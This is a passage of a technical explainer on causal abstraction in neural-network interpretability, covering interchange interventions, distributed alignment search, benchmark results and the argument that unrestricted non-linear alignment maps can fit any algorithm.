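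They also tested GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 inputs. At a faithfulness threshold of 100%, individual hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 80% did not help in choosing between hypotheses that make different claims about what the network computes.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph to find out what a hypothesis is missing. The paper discards inputs that the network gets wrong, and links two of the remaining inputs only if interchanges between them succeed in both directions for every high-level variable. If all the inputs in a set are linked to each other, the hypothesis passes every interchange test on that set. In practice, the paper accepts sets, or buckets, in which 98% of the pairs are linked.

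In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a condition that may be true or false. Li and colleagues found a location that seemed to encode the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%, but this hypothesis was wrong. The graph separated the inputs by whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is false, the answer is o₃, so a location that encodes only o₃ looks as if it encodes the answer. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, such a location would score 13/16, or about 81%, which is close to the observed score. Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the whole formula.

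The method can also show where a hypothesis fails. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model, was given descriptions of ten people filling containers with drinks, along with questions about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the person's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but the hypothesis held well for the first three positions and the last one, and poorly for the six in between.

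Choosing inputs after seeing which interventions succeed risks narrowing the intervention family to fit the results. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by training a classifier to predict an input's bucket, then testing the hypothesis on new inputs. For Gemma, the inputs selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 98%.

Even a bucket that generalises may provide little evidence for the hypothesis. Li and colleagues also studied a set of directions in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to encode the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it reached about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking cities. If the base and source cities share a language, the high-level model predicts that the answer will stay the same, so a patch with no effect would also succeed.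 A bucket supports a claim about a variable only if it contains inputs with different values of that variable and the interchanges between them succeed.

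## Distributed alignment search: intervening on features spread over many neurons

The basic interchange intervention copies whole neurons, so it cannot separate features that share them, such as f = h₁ − h₂ and g = h₁ + h₂. Copying one neuron generally changes both features, and copying both neurons copies both features. Moving (h₁, h₂) from (1, 1) to (2, 0) would change f from 0 to 2 while leaving g at 2.

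The right edit depends on the current state. To set f to 2 without changing g, she has to move the neurons to (2, 0) if they start at (1, 1), but to (4, 2) if they start at (3, 3). In general, the new values are h₁ = (g + 2)/2 and h₂ = (g − 2)/2, where g is the sum the neurons would have had without her edit. A hard intervention cannot do this because it replaces both mechanisms with constants, so g no longer varies with the input.

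### Edits that build on the old mechanism

Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to a more general kind of edit, which they call an interventional. An interventional is a function that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one, whereas hard and soft interventions replace the mechanism with one chosen in advance.

The difference between an interventional and a soft intervention matters when the experimenter makes two edits in a row. Suppose she first sets f to 2 and leaves g alone, then sets g to 6 and leaves f alone. If the second edit is a soft intervention, it discards the neurons' existing mechanisms, including those from the first edit, and f returns to the value the original network computes. If the second edit is an interventional, it modifies the mechanisms the first edit produced, so the neurons end up at (4, 2), where f is 2 and g is 6.

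The paper's example is an edit that sets one digit of a number. Suppose a variable's mechanism returns 427 for some input. The interventional "make the tens digit 5" subtracts the old tens digit's value and adds the new one, giving 427 − 20 + 50 = 457. When the mechanism returns 918, the same interventional gives 958. A hard intervention that set the variable to 457 would produce the right tens digit, but it would also fix the hundreds digit at 4 and the ones digit at 7 for every input.

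The definition is very loose, since an interventional can turn a model into any other model with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues pick out the well-behaved sets of edits by two properties of hard interventions:

- Edits to different variables give the same result in either order.
- When two edits set the same variable, the later one wins, as if the earlier one had never happened.

A set of edits with this structure is an intervention algebra, and its edits correspond one-to-one to the hard interventions on some set of variables. The digit edits qualify. Setting the tens digit to 5 and the units digit to 3 turns 427 into 453 in either order, and setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 8 gives 487. Each digit can therefore count as a variable with values from 0 to 9, even though all the digits belong to a single low-level variable. An edit that flips a binary variable does not qualify,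 because a second flip restores the original value.

The two properties also rule out setting each feature by adjusting h₁ alone. Suppose an experimenter does this, starting from (1, 1). Setting f to 2 moves the activations to (3, 1), and setting g to 2 then returns h₁ to 1, which undoes the first edit. In the opposite order, she ends at (3, 1), where g is 4. Edits that hold the other feature fixed reach (2, 0) in either order. But this check works only if she has thought of g, because a set containing only edits to f passes even if every edit adjusts h₁ alone.

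### A feature tilted by 20 degrees

A change of coordinates automatically provides such a set of edits. Let φ be an invertible map from the hidden state to a list of new variables. The translated model uses φ⁻¹ to convert its state back into neuron activations, applies the network's mechanisms, and uses φ to convert the result into the new variables. This translation loses no information because φ is invertible.

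A hard intervention on a new variable then corresponds to one particular interventional on the neurons, which computes what the old mechanisms give, applies φ, overwrites the target variable, and applies the inverse of φ. Geiger and colleagues prove that under this correspondence the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. This holds for every invertible φ, so exactness at this stage is no evidence that the new variables are meaningful. Such evidence can come only from the next stage, where the researcher groups the new variables into cells and compares them with a high-level model.

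Their example is a small network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are the inputs turned through 20 degrees:

- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The output is 1 if 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2 (with unrounded weights), and 0 otherwise.

If x₂ is 0 and x₁ changes from 0 to 1, the first neuron rises by 0.94 and the second falls by 0.34, so neither neuron alone represents x₁. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives r₁ = 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂ and r₂ = 0.34y₁ + 0.94y₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. The same change now affects only r₁, and the output is 1 exactly when r₁ + r₂ = 2.

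An interchange intervention shows the practical difference. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying only the value of x₁ from the source gives the high-level model two 1s, and it outputs 1.

| State | Neurons (y₁, y₂) | Rotated (r₁, r₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Source | (0.94, −0.34) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Base with y₁ copied | (0.94, 0.94) | (0.56, 1.20) | 0 |
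| Base with r₁ copied | (1.28, 0.60) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Copying y₁ changes only one neuron, but it is a fat-handed intervention on the features because it moves r₁ only part of the way and also pushes r₂ from 1 to 1.20. Copying r₁ changes only one of the rotated coordinates. It is fat-handed over the neurons because it changes both of them, and each has its own connection to the output.

This network answers True only when the sum is exactly 2. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that answers True for any sum above a threshold. Copying a single neuron gives a wrong answer in that version too, and copying a rotated coordinate gives the right one.

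### How the algorithm finds the rotation

Here the researcher knows the angle because she built the network. In a trained network nobody knows it, and the hidden state may have thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the 2023 paper introduced, finds a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Write down the high-level model, choose a hidden vector in the network, and decide how many dimensions k each high-level variable gets. In a language model, choosing the vector means choosing a layer and a position in the text.
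2. Draw a base and a source input, and compute the output that the high-level model gives after the interchange. This output is the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each hidden vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates vectors (and may reflect them) without stretching them.
4. In the rotated base vector, overwrite the variable's k coordinates with those of the source.
5. Multiply the result by the inverse of R to get neuron activations again, and let the later layers compute the output.
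6. Compute the loss, which is low if the network gives the target output a high probability.
7. Adjust R slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with further pairs. The network's weights and the high-level model stay as they were.
8. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in the training.

With several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source.

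Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the swap in a form that makes clear what it leaves alone. If π projects a vector onto the chosen subspace, the new hidden state is

h_new = πh_source + (I − π)h_base.

The first term is the source's component inside the subspace, and the second is the base's component perpendicular to it. For f = h₁ − h₂, the subspace is the line along (1, −1). A base of (1, 1) and a source of (3, 1) give (2, 0), which has the source's value of f and the base's value of g.

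DAS uses gradient descent instead of testing every possible set of neurons, which quickly becomes impractical. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32. Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured roughly one second per test, so trying them all would take 19 years, compared with about eight minutes for DAS.

The researcher still has to choose the layer, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard DAS also requires a manual search over k. A later variant, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace along with R. It multiplies the rotated coordinates by a mask whose entries start between 0 and 1 and move to 0 or 1 during training.

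A high score on the training pairs is weak evidence, because R is learned from the results. A researcher who wanted a particular output could already get it by counting only certain realizers, and gradient descent now automates the search for a convenient set. The held-out pairs in step 8 are a partial safeguard, because R has to work for combinations of inputs that were not used to learn it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a case where that test failed. It used Boundless DAS to search for a variable in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a language model. The learned subspaces took up just over half of the hidden state, yet on 64 held-out pairs the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Scores were just as poor on the pairs used to select the intervention, so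 the search never found a good rotation, rather than finding one that failed to generalize. This counts against the hypothesis at that location, but not conclusively, since gradient descent can miss a good rotation even if one exists.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied DAS to the hierarchical equality task, using a trained network instead of the hand-built one. The trained network had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and had perfect accuracy on objects absent from its training data.

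The study compared three high-level models. One computes whether the two objects in each pair match, one does this only for the left pair, and one stores only the identity of the first object and leaves every comparison to the final step. All three solve the task, so the network's answers alone cannot distinguish them.

The paper compares DAS with two baselines that use whole neurons. One searches through blocks of adjacent neurons. The other takes the learned rotation and replaces it with the nearest assignment of variables to single neurons. These are the scores in the first layer, with the best setting of DAS in each row:

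| High-level variables | DAS | Block search | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Left equality relation only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The labels were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. DAS clearly beats the baselines in the first two rows, though the block search was a weak baseline. In the first row, the block search scored lower than an assignment of neurons derived from the rotation, so it had missed better groups of neurons. The third row matters more for interpreting the method, because the same optimiser, with the same freedom to rotate, failed to make the first object's identity fit. In the second layer, DAS never scored above 67% for any of the three models, and in the third layer it stayed close to 50%.

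These scores come from the pairs used in training. The paper also plots results for both training and held-out pairs over the course of training.

Their second network was BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer at each text position, which they trained further on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The network has to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses such relations. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached 100%, against 51% for the nearest assignment to neurons. (The paper's block-search scores for this task are identical to those for the equality task in every column, which looks like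 a copying error.)

Both networks thus reached an IIA of 100%, but a further experiment showed that their subspaces encoded different information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues froze the first rotation and learned a second one inside the subspace it had found, to test whether that subspace encoded the individual items being compared. In BERT, half of the entailment subspace encoded the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore held the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. An IIA of 100% for "the first word entails the second" did not show that BERT had already compared them. In the equality network, the same procedure found no sign of the first object's identity, with an IIA of about 50%, so that network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects.

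They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answer the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer contains many directions that happen to influence the output usefully. They read this as confirmation that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The result also means that a high score is less impressive when the hidden layer is larger, which is one reason to compare it with the score of a random network of the same size.

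### DAS on a public benchmark

The method's inventors chose both of these tasks. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides a common test. One of its tracks covers circuits, the components and connections that drive a behaviour. The other uses IIA to score how well methods locate the variables of a given high-level model in a language model's hidden states.

One of these variables is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks for their colour, and labels the options X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the answer is C. In the source prompt, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the correct option is fourth. If an intervention transfers only the position, the model should answer A, the fourth label in the base. If it also transfers the source's label, the model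 may answer D, which counts as an error.

The table shows the mean IIA across layers for this variable in two models, with the best layer's IIA in parentheses. A mask is a learned choice of which coordinates to swap. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. Sparse autoencoder features come from a separate network trained to represent each hidden state with a few active features.

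| What the method swaps | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden vector | 44% (77%) | 46% (68%) |
| A random subspace | 33% (33%) | 33% (33%) |
| Neurons chosen by a mask | 63% (84%) | 66% (73%) |
| Principal components chosen by a mask | 52% (81%) | 53% (74%) |
| Sparse autoencoder features chosen by a mask | 51% (65%) | 58% (65%) |
| A subspace learned by DAS | 77% (93%) | 77% (91%) |

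Muratore and Mathis added the random row, and the other rows are the benchmark's published baselines. Among those baselines, DAS has the highest mean in all ten combinations of model and variable for these questions and a similar set of school science questions. It beats a mask on neurons by 3 to 40 points. Learning the directions evidently helps, and ready-made features from a sparse autoencoder did no better here than neurons.

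DAS doesn't work everywhere, though. For the carried one in two-digit addition, it averaged 54% on Llama but only 31% on Gemma, where a random subspace scored 26%. The scores for this task differ between versions of the benchmark paper. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on MIB in which participants made significant gains in locating variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps. But a non-linear map that is flexible enough can make almost any hypothesis fit.

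Muratore and Mathis tested how much of the high-level model DAS needs. Like DAS, their method learns a linear subspace, but it requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for how an interchange should change the answer. It performed about as well as DAS with the same data and training budget, because the DAS loss uses only the high-level model's final output. DAS therefore cannot distinguish between two algorithms that predict the same outputs for the tested interchanges, even if their internal steps differ. Muratore and Mathis also acknowledge that more than one subspace may support the same interchanges.

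They trained their subspace on the network's own answer probabilities rather than on correct answers, which made a difference where the network was wrong. In 111 test pairs, Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. After the swap, it gave that wrong answer in 85.9% of cases with their subspace, compared with 72.1% with one trained on correct answers. Training on labels from a high-level model that always solves the task can pull the learned directions away from what the network represents.

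Changing the form of the question is a harder test than using held-out pairs. Muratore and Mathis froze subspaces for the position variable and relabelled the options. With lowercase letters, every learned subspace, including the one from DAS, scored 100%. With digits, the result depended on the direction of the transfer. A source with digit labels moved an ordinary base to the right position in at least 92% of pairs, but a base with digit labels followed the source in fewer than half, although Gemma answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. The subspace evidently encodes position independently of the source's labels, but the network does not rely on it alone when the labels are digits, which was not detectable from IIA on the original labels.

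### What the map holds fixed

The choice of φ determines how to read a feature, because the feature is one of the new coordinates or a block of them. It also determines the other coordinates, which stay fixed while the experimenter sets the feature. Two choices of φ can read the feature in the same way but differ in these other coordinates.

The network with y = 2h₁ + h₂ makes the second choice visible. Suppose it starts at (1, 1), where y is 3, and the experimenter wants to raise S = h₁ + h₂ from 2 to 4. Three invertible maps read S in exactly the same way and differ only in the other coordinate:

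| Coordinates | Held fixed | New state | New y | Effect of S on y, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and h₁ − h₂ | the difference | (2, 2) | 6 | 1.5 |
| S and h₂ | the second neuron | (3, 1) | 7 | 2 |
| S and h₁ | the first neuron | (1, 3) | 5 | 1 |

All three translated models are exact and describe the same network, but S has a different effect on y in each. The first has the equation y = 1.5S + 0.5(h₁ − h₂), the second y = 2S − h₂, and the third y = S + h₁.

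The ambiguity objection was that setting S to 4 could mean moving to any of infinitely many realizers. φ determines exactly one realizer for each starting state, so setting S to 4 has a definite effect in every run. But that effect depends on the choice of φ. A researcher could previously make any of several models exact by leaving realizers out of the intervention family, and here she can do it by choosing what goes alongside S.

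The ambiguity can also return if the high-level model ignores the other coordinate. In the first row of the table, setting S to 4 gives y = 6 when the two neurons started out equal, but y = 7 when the first was larger by 2. A high-level model with only S and y must get at least one of these values wrong, and testing it on held-out pairs with both kinds of base will reveal the error.

DAS considers only rotations, so intervening on a feature always leaves the part of the hidden state perpendicular to it unchanged. Of the three maps, only the first is a rotation, once its coordinates are scaled to preserve length. This restriction gives the experimenter a single answer, but it is a property of the method, not a finding about the network.

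The side-effect objection also depends on φ. In the network with y = g, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0) raises f from 0 to 2 and leaves the output unchanged. This edit changes both variables in the coordinates h₁ and h₂, but only f in the coordinates f and g. It is therefore clean in the latter, and the experimenter correctly finds that f has no effect. In the coordinates f and h₂, the edit again changes both variables. The clean way to raise f to 2 in those coordinates is to move to (3, 1), which raises the output from 2 to 4. An edit that is fat-handed over neurons can thus be clean over features, but only relative to φ, so a claim to have changed only one feature is incomplete unless it specifies which other coordinates were held fixed.

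## Why an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm

DAS searches only among rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible φ. The extra freedom is useful because a network may store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, like the "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible map, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. A perfect match would then be no evidence for one algorithm over another.

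### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns the kind of abstraction that DAS looks for, which Sutter and colleagues call an input-restricted distributed abstraction. The researcher chooses φ and the cells for each layer, and tests only interchange interventions, including ones whose source run already contains an interchange. Any algorithm for a task is such an abstraction of any network if five conditions hold:

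- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them all in a numbered list.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
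- The network solves the task.

The sets of possible texts and digital images are countable, and large networks have more than enough neurons. A language model with a very large vocabulary may in principle be unable to rank some words first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has random weights, then with probability 1 it meets the condition that inputs never share a hidden state. This condition looks more demanding because operations such as ReLU can discard information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the condition still holds after training by gradient descent. They also found no two prompts that shared a hidden state in billions of comparisons on six language models, and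 wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states.

### How the map does the work

The proof relies on the fact that a hidden state that retains all the information about the input can be transformed into whatever variables a proposed algorithm uses. For example, suppose a small network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, copies them into hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.5. It therefore computes "x₁ and x₂" without comparing the inputs. Now suppose a researcher claims that the network first computes whether the inputs match (S), then outputs 1 if they match and x₁ is 1. Her algorithm gives the right answer for every input, so only interventions could refute her claim.

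She first relabels the four hidden states that inputs produce. Her φ sends (0, 0) to (10, 10), (0, 1) to (20, 20), (1, 0) to (30, 30) and (1, 1) to (40, 40), so either new coordinate alone identifies the input. She assigns the first coordinate to S and leaves the second out of the high-level model. The cell map is then a list in which 10 and 40 mean the inputs match, and 20 and 30 mean they don't.

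An interchange intervention combines the source's first coordinate with the base's second. If the source is (0, 0) and the base is (1, 0), the result is (10, 30). No input produces this pair, so she can choose which neuron activations it corresponds to. In her algorithm, S is now True and x₁ is still 1, so the output should be 1. She therefore defines the inverse of φ to map (10, 30) to a hidden state that makes the network output 1, such as (2, 2).

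| Source | Base | New coordinates | Algorithm's output | Neurons she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 30) | 1 | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (40, 30) | 1 | (3, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (20, 40) | 0 | (−1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (30, 30) | 0 | (1, 0), as in a normal run |

There are sixteen pairs of source and base inputs. Four use the same input twice and change nothing. Each of the other twelve needs its own hidden state, and she can choose from infinitely many on either side of 1.5. Her algorithm then passes all sixteen tests, although the network never computes whether the inputs match. She made that comparison herself when she worked out the algorithm's output for each pair, before choosing the hidden states.

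Sutter and colleagues do the same in every layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables. Inputs produce only countably many hidden states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can always give each state a unique number in every coordinate. There are also always enough hidden states for the swapped combinations, because a small enough change to a hidden state doesn't change the network's answer. The spare neuron preserves the base input, as the second coordinate does in the example.

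### What becomes of a clean intervention

In the new coordinates, moving the neurons from (1, 0) to (2, 2) is a clean intervention on S because it changes the coordinate for S and leaves the other one unchanged. With a rotation, setting a variable can only move hidden states along the same few directions, whatever the base, while an unrestricted φ allows a separate choice of destination for each base state. Almost any rule for editing hidden states can then count as cleanly setting some variable, as long as applying the rule twice gives the same result as applying it once.

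This answers all three fat-handedness objections, but it does so for every algorithm. The realizers of S belong to its cell by definition. They have the same effects, since copying either 10 or 40 into a run on (1, 0) gives an output of 1, but only because the researcher chose the neurons to make them agree. Nothing else changes, because she has defined "everything else" as the second coordinate. The agreement condition was useful because a claim about a feature could fail to meet it. When φ is unrestricted, every algorithm that solves the task meets it, so she can conclude little more from a perfect score than that the network solves the task, retains its inputs and has enough neurons.

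### High scores on untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of φ. The first was the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, and they searched for the best neurons to assign to each variable. The second was orthogonal maps, which DAS uses. The third was non-linear maps, for which they used a reversible residual network (RevNet). A RevNet has an exact inverse, and they could make it more flexible by adding layers or neurons.

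The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task and a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. With orthogonal alignment maps, IIA for the two hypotheses about equality relations dropped substantially in the last layer, as it had in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer RevNet as the alignment map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent discovery about where the network keeps these variables therefore depended on restricting the maps to orthogonal ones.

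On networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most flexible RevNet reached an IIA of over 80%. Unlike a rotation in a small random network, a RevNet can evidently create new behaviour from random structure. These networks violate the theorem's condition that they solve the task, but the proof uses that condition only for hidden states that some input produces. An interchange between different inputs usually creates a state that no input produces, and φ can map that state wherever the algorithm requires.

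IIA stayed around 50% with every map, even a RevNet, for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. This appears to conflict with the theorem. Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the network had lost this information. No two of 1.28 million random inputs shared a hidden state, so the network seems to have kept it. But inputs with the same two equality values could produce nearly identical hidden states. In the last layer, the smallest distance between such states was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in at least one equality value.

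A RevNet trained on only 1,000 interventions reproduced the algorithm's output for over 99% of them. When trained on the full 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55%, even on its training data. The researchers concluded that the RevNet probably lacked the capacity for such an intricate map. The failure still reflects how close the network being analyzed had come to discarding the objects' identities, but it doesn't show that no suitable φ exists.

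The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the indirect object identification task, a prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct continuation is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned.

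Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, yet a RevNet aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four models at random initialisation. The two smallest models scored lower after training, possibly because their hidden states had become harder for the RevNet to tell apart. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model with different random seeds and found a perfect alignment for most of them. Even complex maps failed for one version, which they attribute mainly to poor training of the map.

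### Maps that have to work on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues stress that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn φ from limited data or that a learned φ will work on new inputs. The φ in the proof requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states, which they call a form of extreme overfitting. In the small network above, φ amounts to a list of sixteen cases. If a new input produced the hidden state (0.9, 1), the list would have no entry for it, so its value of S would depend on how the researcher happened to define φ outside the list.

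One of their experiments supports this reply. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers tested the maps on new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a RevNet still scored perfectly and an orthogonal map did reasonably well. The ordinary test had not shown this difference between the two networks. The maps for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names, whereas the trained model represents the order of the names in a way that carries over to new ones.

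Other experiments are less reassuring. In the equality task, each object is a list of four random numbers, so practically every object in the test data was new, and the RevNet still scored over 80% on untrained networks. A further task used two formulas that are logically equivalent:

- (P and Q) or (Q and R)
- Q and (P or R)

P, Q and R each state that a certain pair of objects matches. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute the first formula step by step, adjusting its weights until interchange interventions on chosen neurons succeeded. They trained another to compute the second formula in the same way.

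With orthogonal maps, each network matched its own formula almost perfectly in the layer where the researchers had trained it to store the variables. The rival formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With a RevNet as the map, the difference almost disappeared in the first network, and both formulas scored 100% in the second. The researchers knew which algorithm each network used and tested the maps on new objects, but they could no longer distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one by the RevNet's scores.

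Requiring φ to generalise therefore makes a successful alignment informative again, but the result depends on more than the network. The map constructed in the proof would handle interchanges between new names as easily as old ones, even in the untrained model. The map that failed there was of a particular kind, trained in a particular way on particular names. A claim that φ generalises has to specify the learning procedure and how far the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

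### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer required the system's states to map onto the computation's states in the same sequence. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this is far too easy to satisfy. If a rock passes through three different physical states, anyone can label them as the three steps of some program. David Chalmers replied that the computation's state should have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the system, and that the parts should affect one another as the components do.

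*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. Causal abstraction already includes the kind of requirement that Chalmers added, but with an unrestricted φ we can redefine the parts until they meet it.

They are inclined to accept the result. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a change of coordinates, and this minimal notion allows any change of coordinates. They argue that someone with a purely interventionist view of causal explanation, like Woodward's, has no reason to object, because the map gives perfect control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables and lets an experimenter set one of them without disturbing the rest. The proof could even provide a method for such control.

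Geiger and colleagues think an unrestricted alignment map φ may fit an algorithm to a system without giving a good explanation of it. Researchers usually want an explanation that also predicts what a system will do with new kinds of input or after further training. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether both pairs match or both don't. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. This prediction depends on the arrows affecting the same internal variable as the faces did. Geiger and colleagues think that is unlikely if φ picks out variables unrelated to how the system works.

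They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two numbers. They also note that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. Sutter and colleagues had this difficulty with the identity of the first object, but RevNets scored close to perfect for most of the other hypotheses.

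Under this reply, saying that a network implements an algorithm asserts almost nothing. The factual claim is that the algorithm explains the network, which a failed prediction can refute. But predictions about ordinary behaviour can't distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers, such as the two formulas in the logic task. The formulas would differ in the mistakes they predict if the network got an intermediate variable wrong, or in the results they predict for interchange interventions on new kinds of object without changing φ. An experimenter can check either of these, so the reply does provide a test of φ. It doesn't provide a general rule for which maps to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between systems and tasks.

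### Restricting the map in advance

The remaining option is to limit φ before looking at any results. DAS does this by assuming the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode variables along directions in the hidden state. In the small network that computes "x₁ and x₂", no linear map, orthogonal or not, can make the false claim about S pass. When copying from (0, 0) into (1, 0) or from (0, 1) into (1, 1), the source's h₁ is 1 lower than the base's and h₂ is the same. Any linear φ therefore changes the neurons by the same amount in both cases. But the algorithm requires h₁ + h₂ to rise from 1 to more than 1.5 in the first case and to fall from 2 to 1.5 or less in the second.

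The lack of a linear map that fits is a fact about the network, but it counts against the algorithm only if the network encodes its variables linearly. One argument for assuming it does is that each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum, so later parts of a network can easily read out information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues also report that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some features need more than one dimension.

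A researcher who doesn't want to assume linearity has to weigh the accuracy of φ against its complexity. The same problem arose with probes, because a complex enough probe can memorise which hidden states go with which labels. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate. John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured how much a probe could memorise, to allow for it. Others reported accuracy at each level of complexity, or penalised probes that needed a long description. None of these remedies settled how complex a probe may be.

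Comparing alignment maps of different complexity does reveal facts about the model. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The RevNet's high score is therefore no sign that the model has learned the task. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training, and orthogonal maps came close only once training was complete. The algorithm thus became easier to find as the model learned, which is a change in the model itself. But these results don't show how complex a map can be before it should no longer count.

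The scores of orthogonal maps followed the model's own performance most closely, so Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour the linear hypothesis here, but they could not justify this intuition formally. Orthogonal maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task themselves. A successful linear map is not always faithful either, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can fit spurious features.

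## Linear alignment maps that join causally unrelated directions

A linear φ cannot treat every hidden state separately, but the researcher can still choose what stays fixed while she sets a feature, so the side-effect objection still applies.

Suppose the hidden state of a small language model has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The second, n, is −2 for a singular subject and 2 for a plural one. The model produces a singular verb if n is below −1 and a plural verb if n is above 1, and g has no effect on the verb. A researcher takes a sentence about one man, where the state is (−1, −2), and sets the gender to feminine. Two linear maps read gender in exactly the same way but give different results:

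| Coordinates | Before | After setting z₁ to 1 | New (g, n) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = g, z₂ = n | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | (1, −2) | singular |
| z₁ = g, z₂ = n − 3g | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | plural |

Under the second map, raising g by 2 while holding n − 3g at 1 also raises n by 6. The intervention changes only one of the map's coordinates, but it makes gender look like a cause of verb number. By contrast, an ordinary sentence about one woman gives the state (1, −2) and a singular verb.

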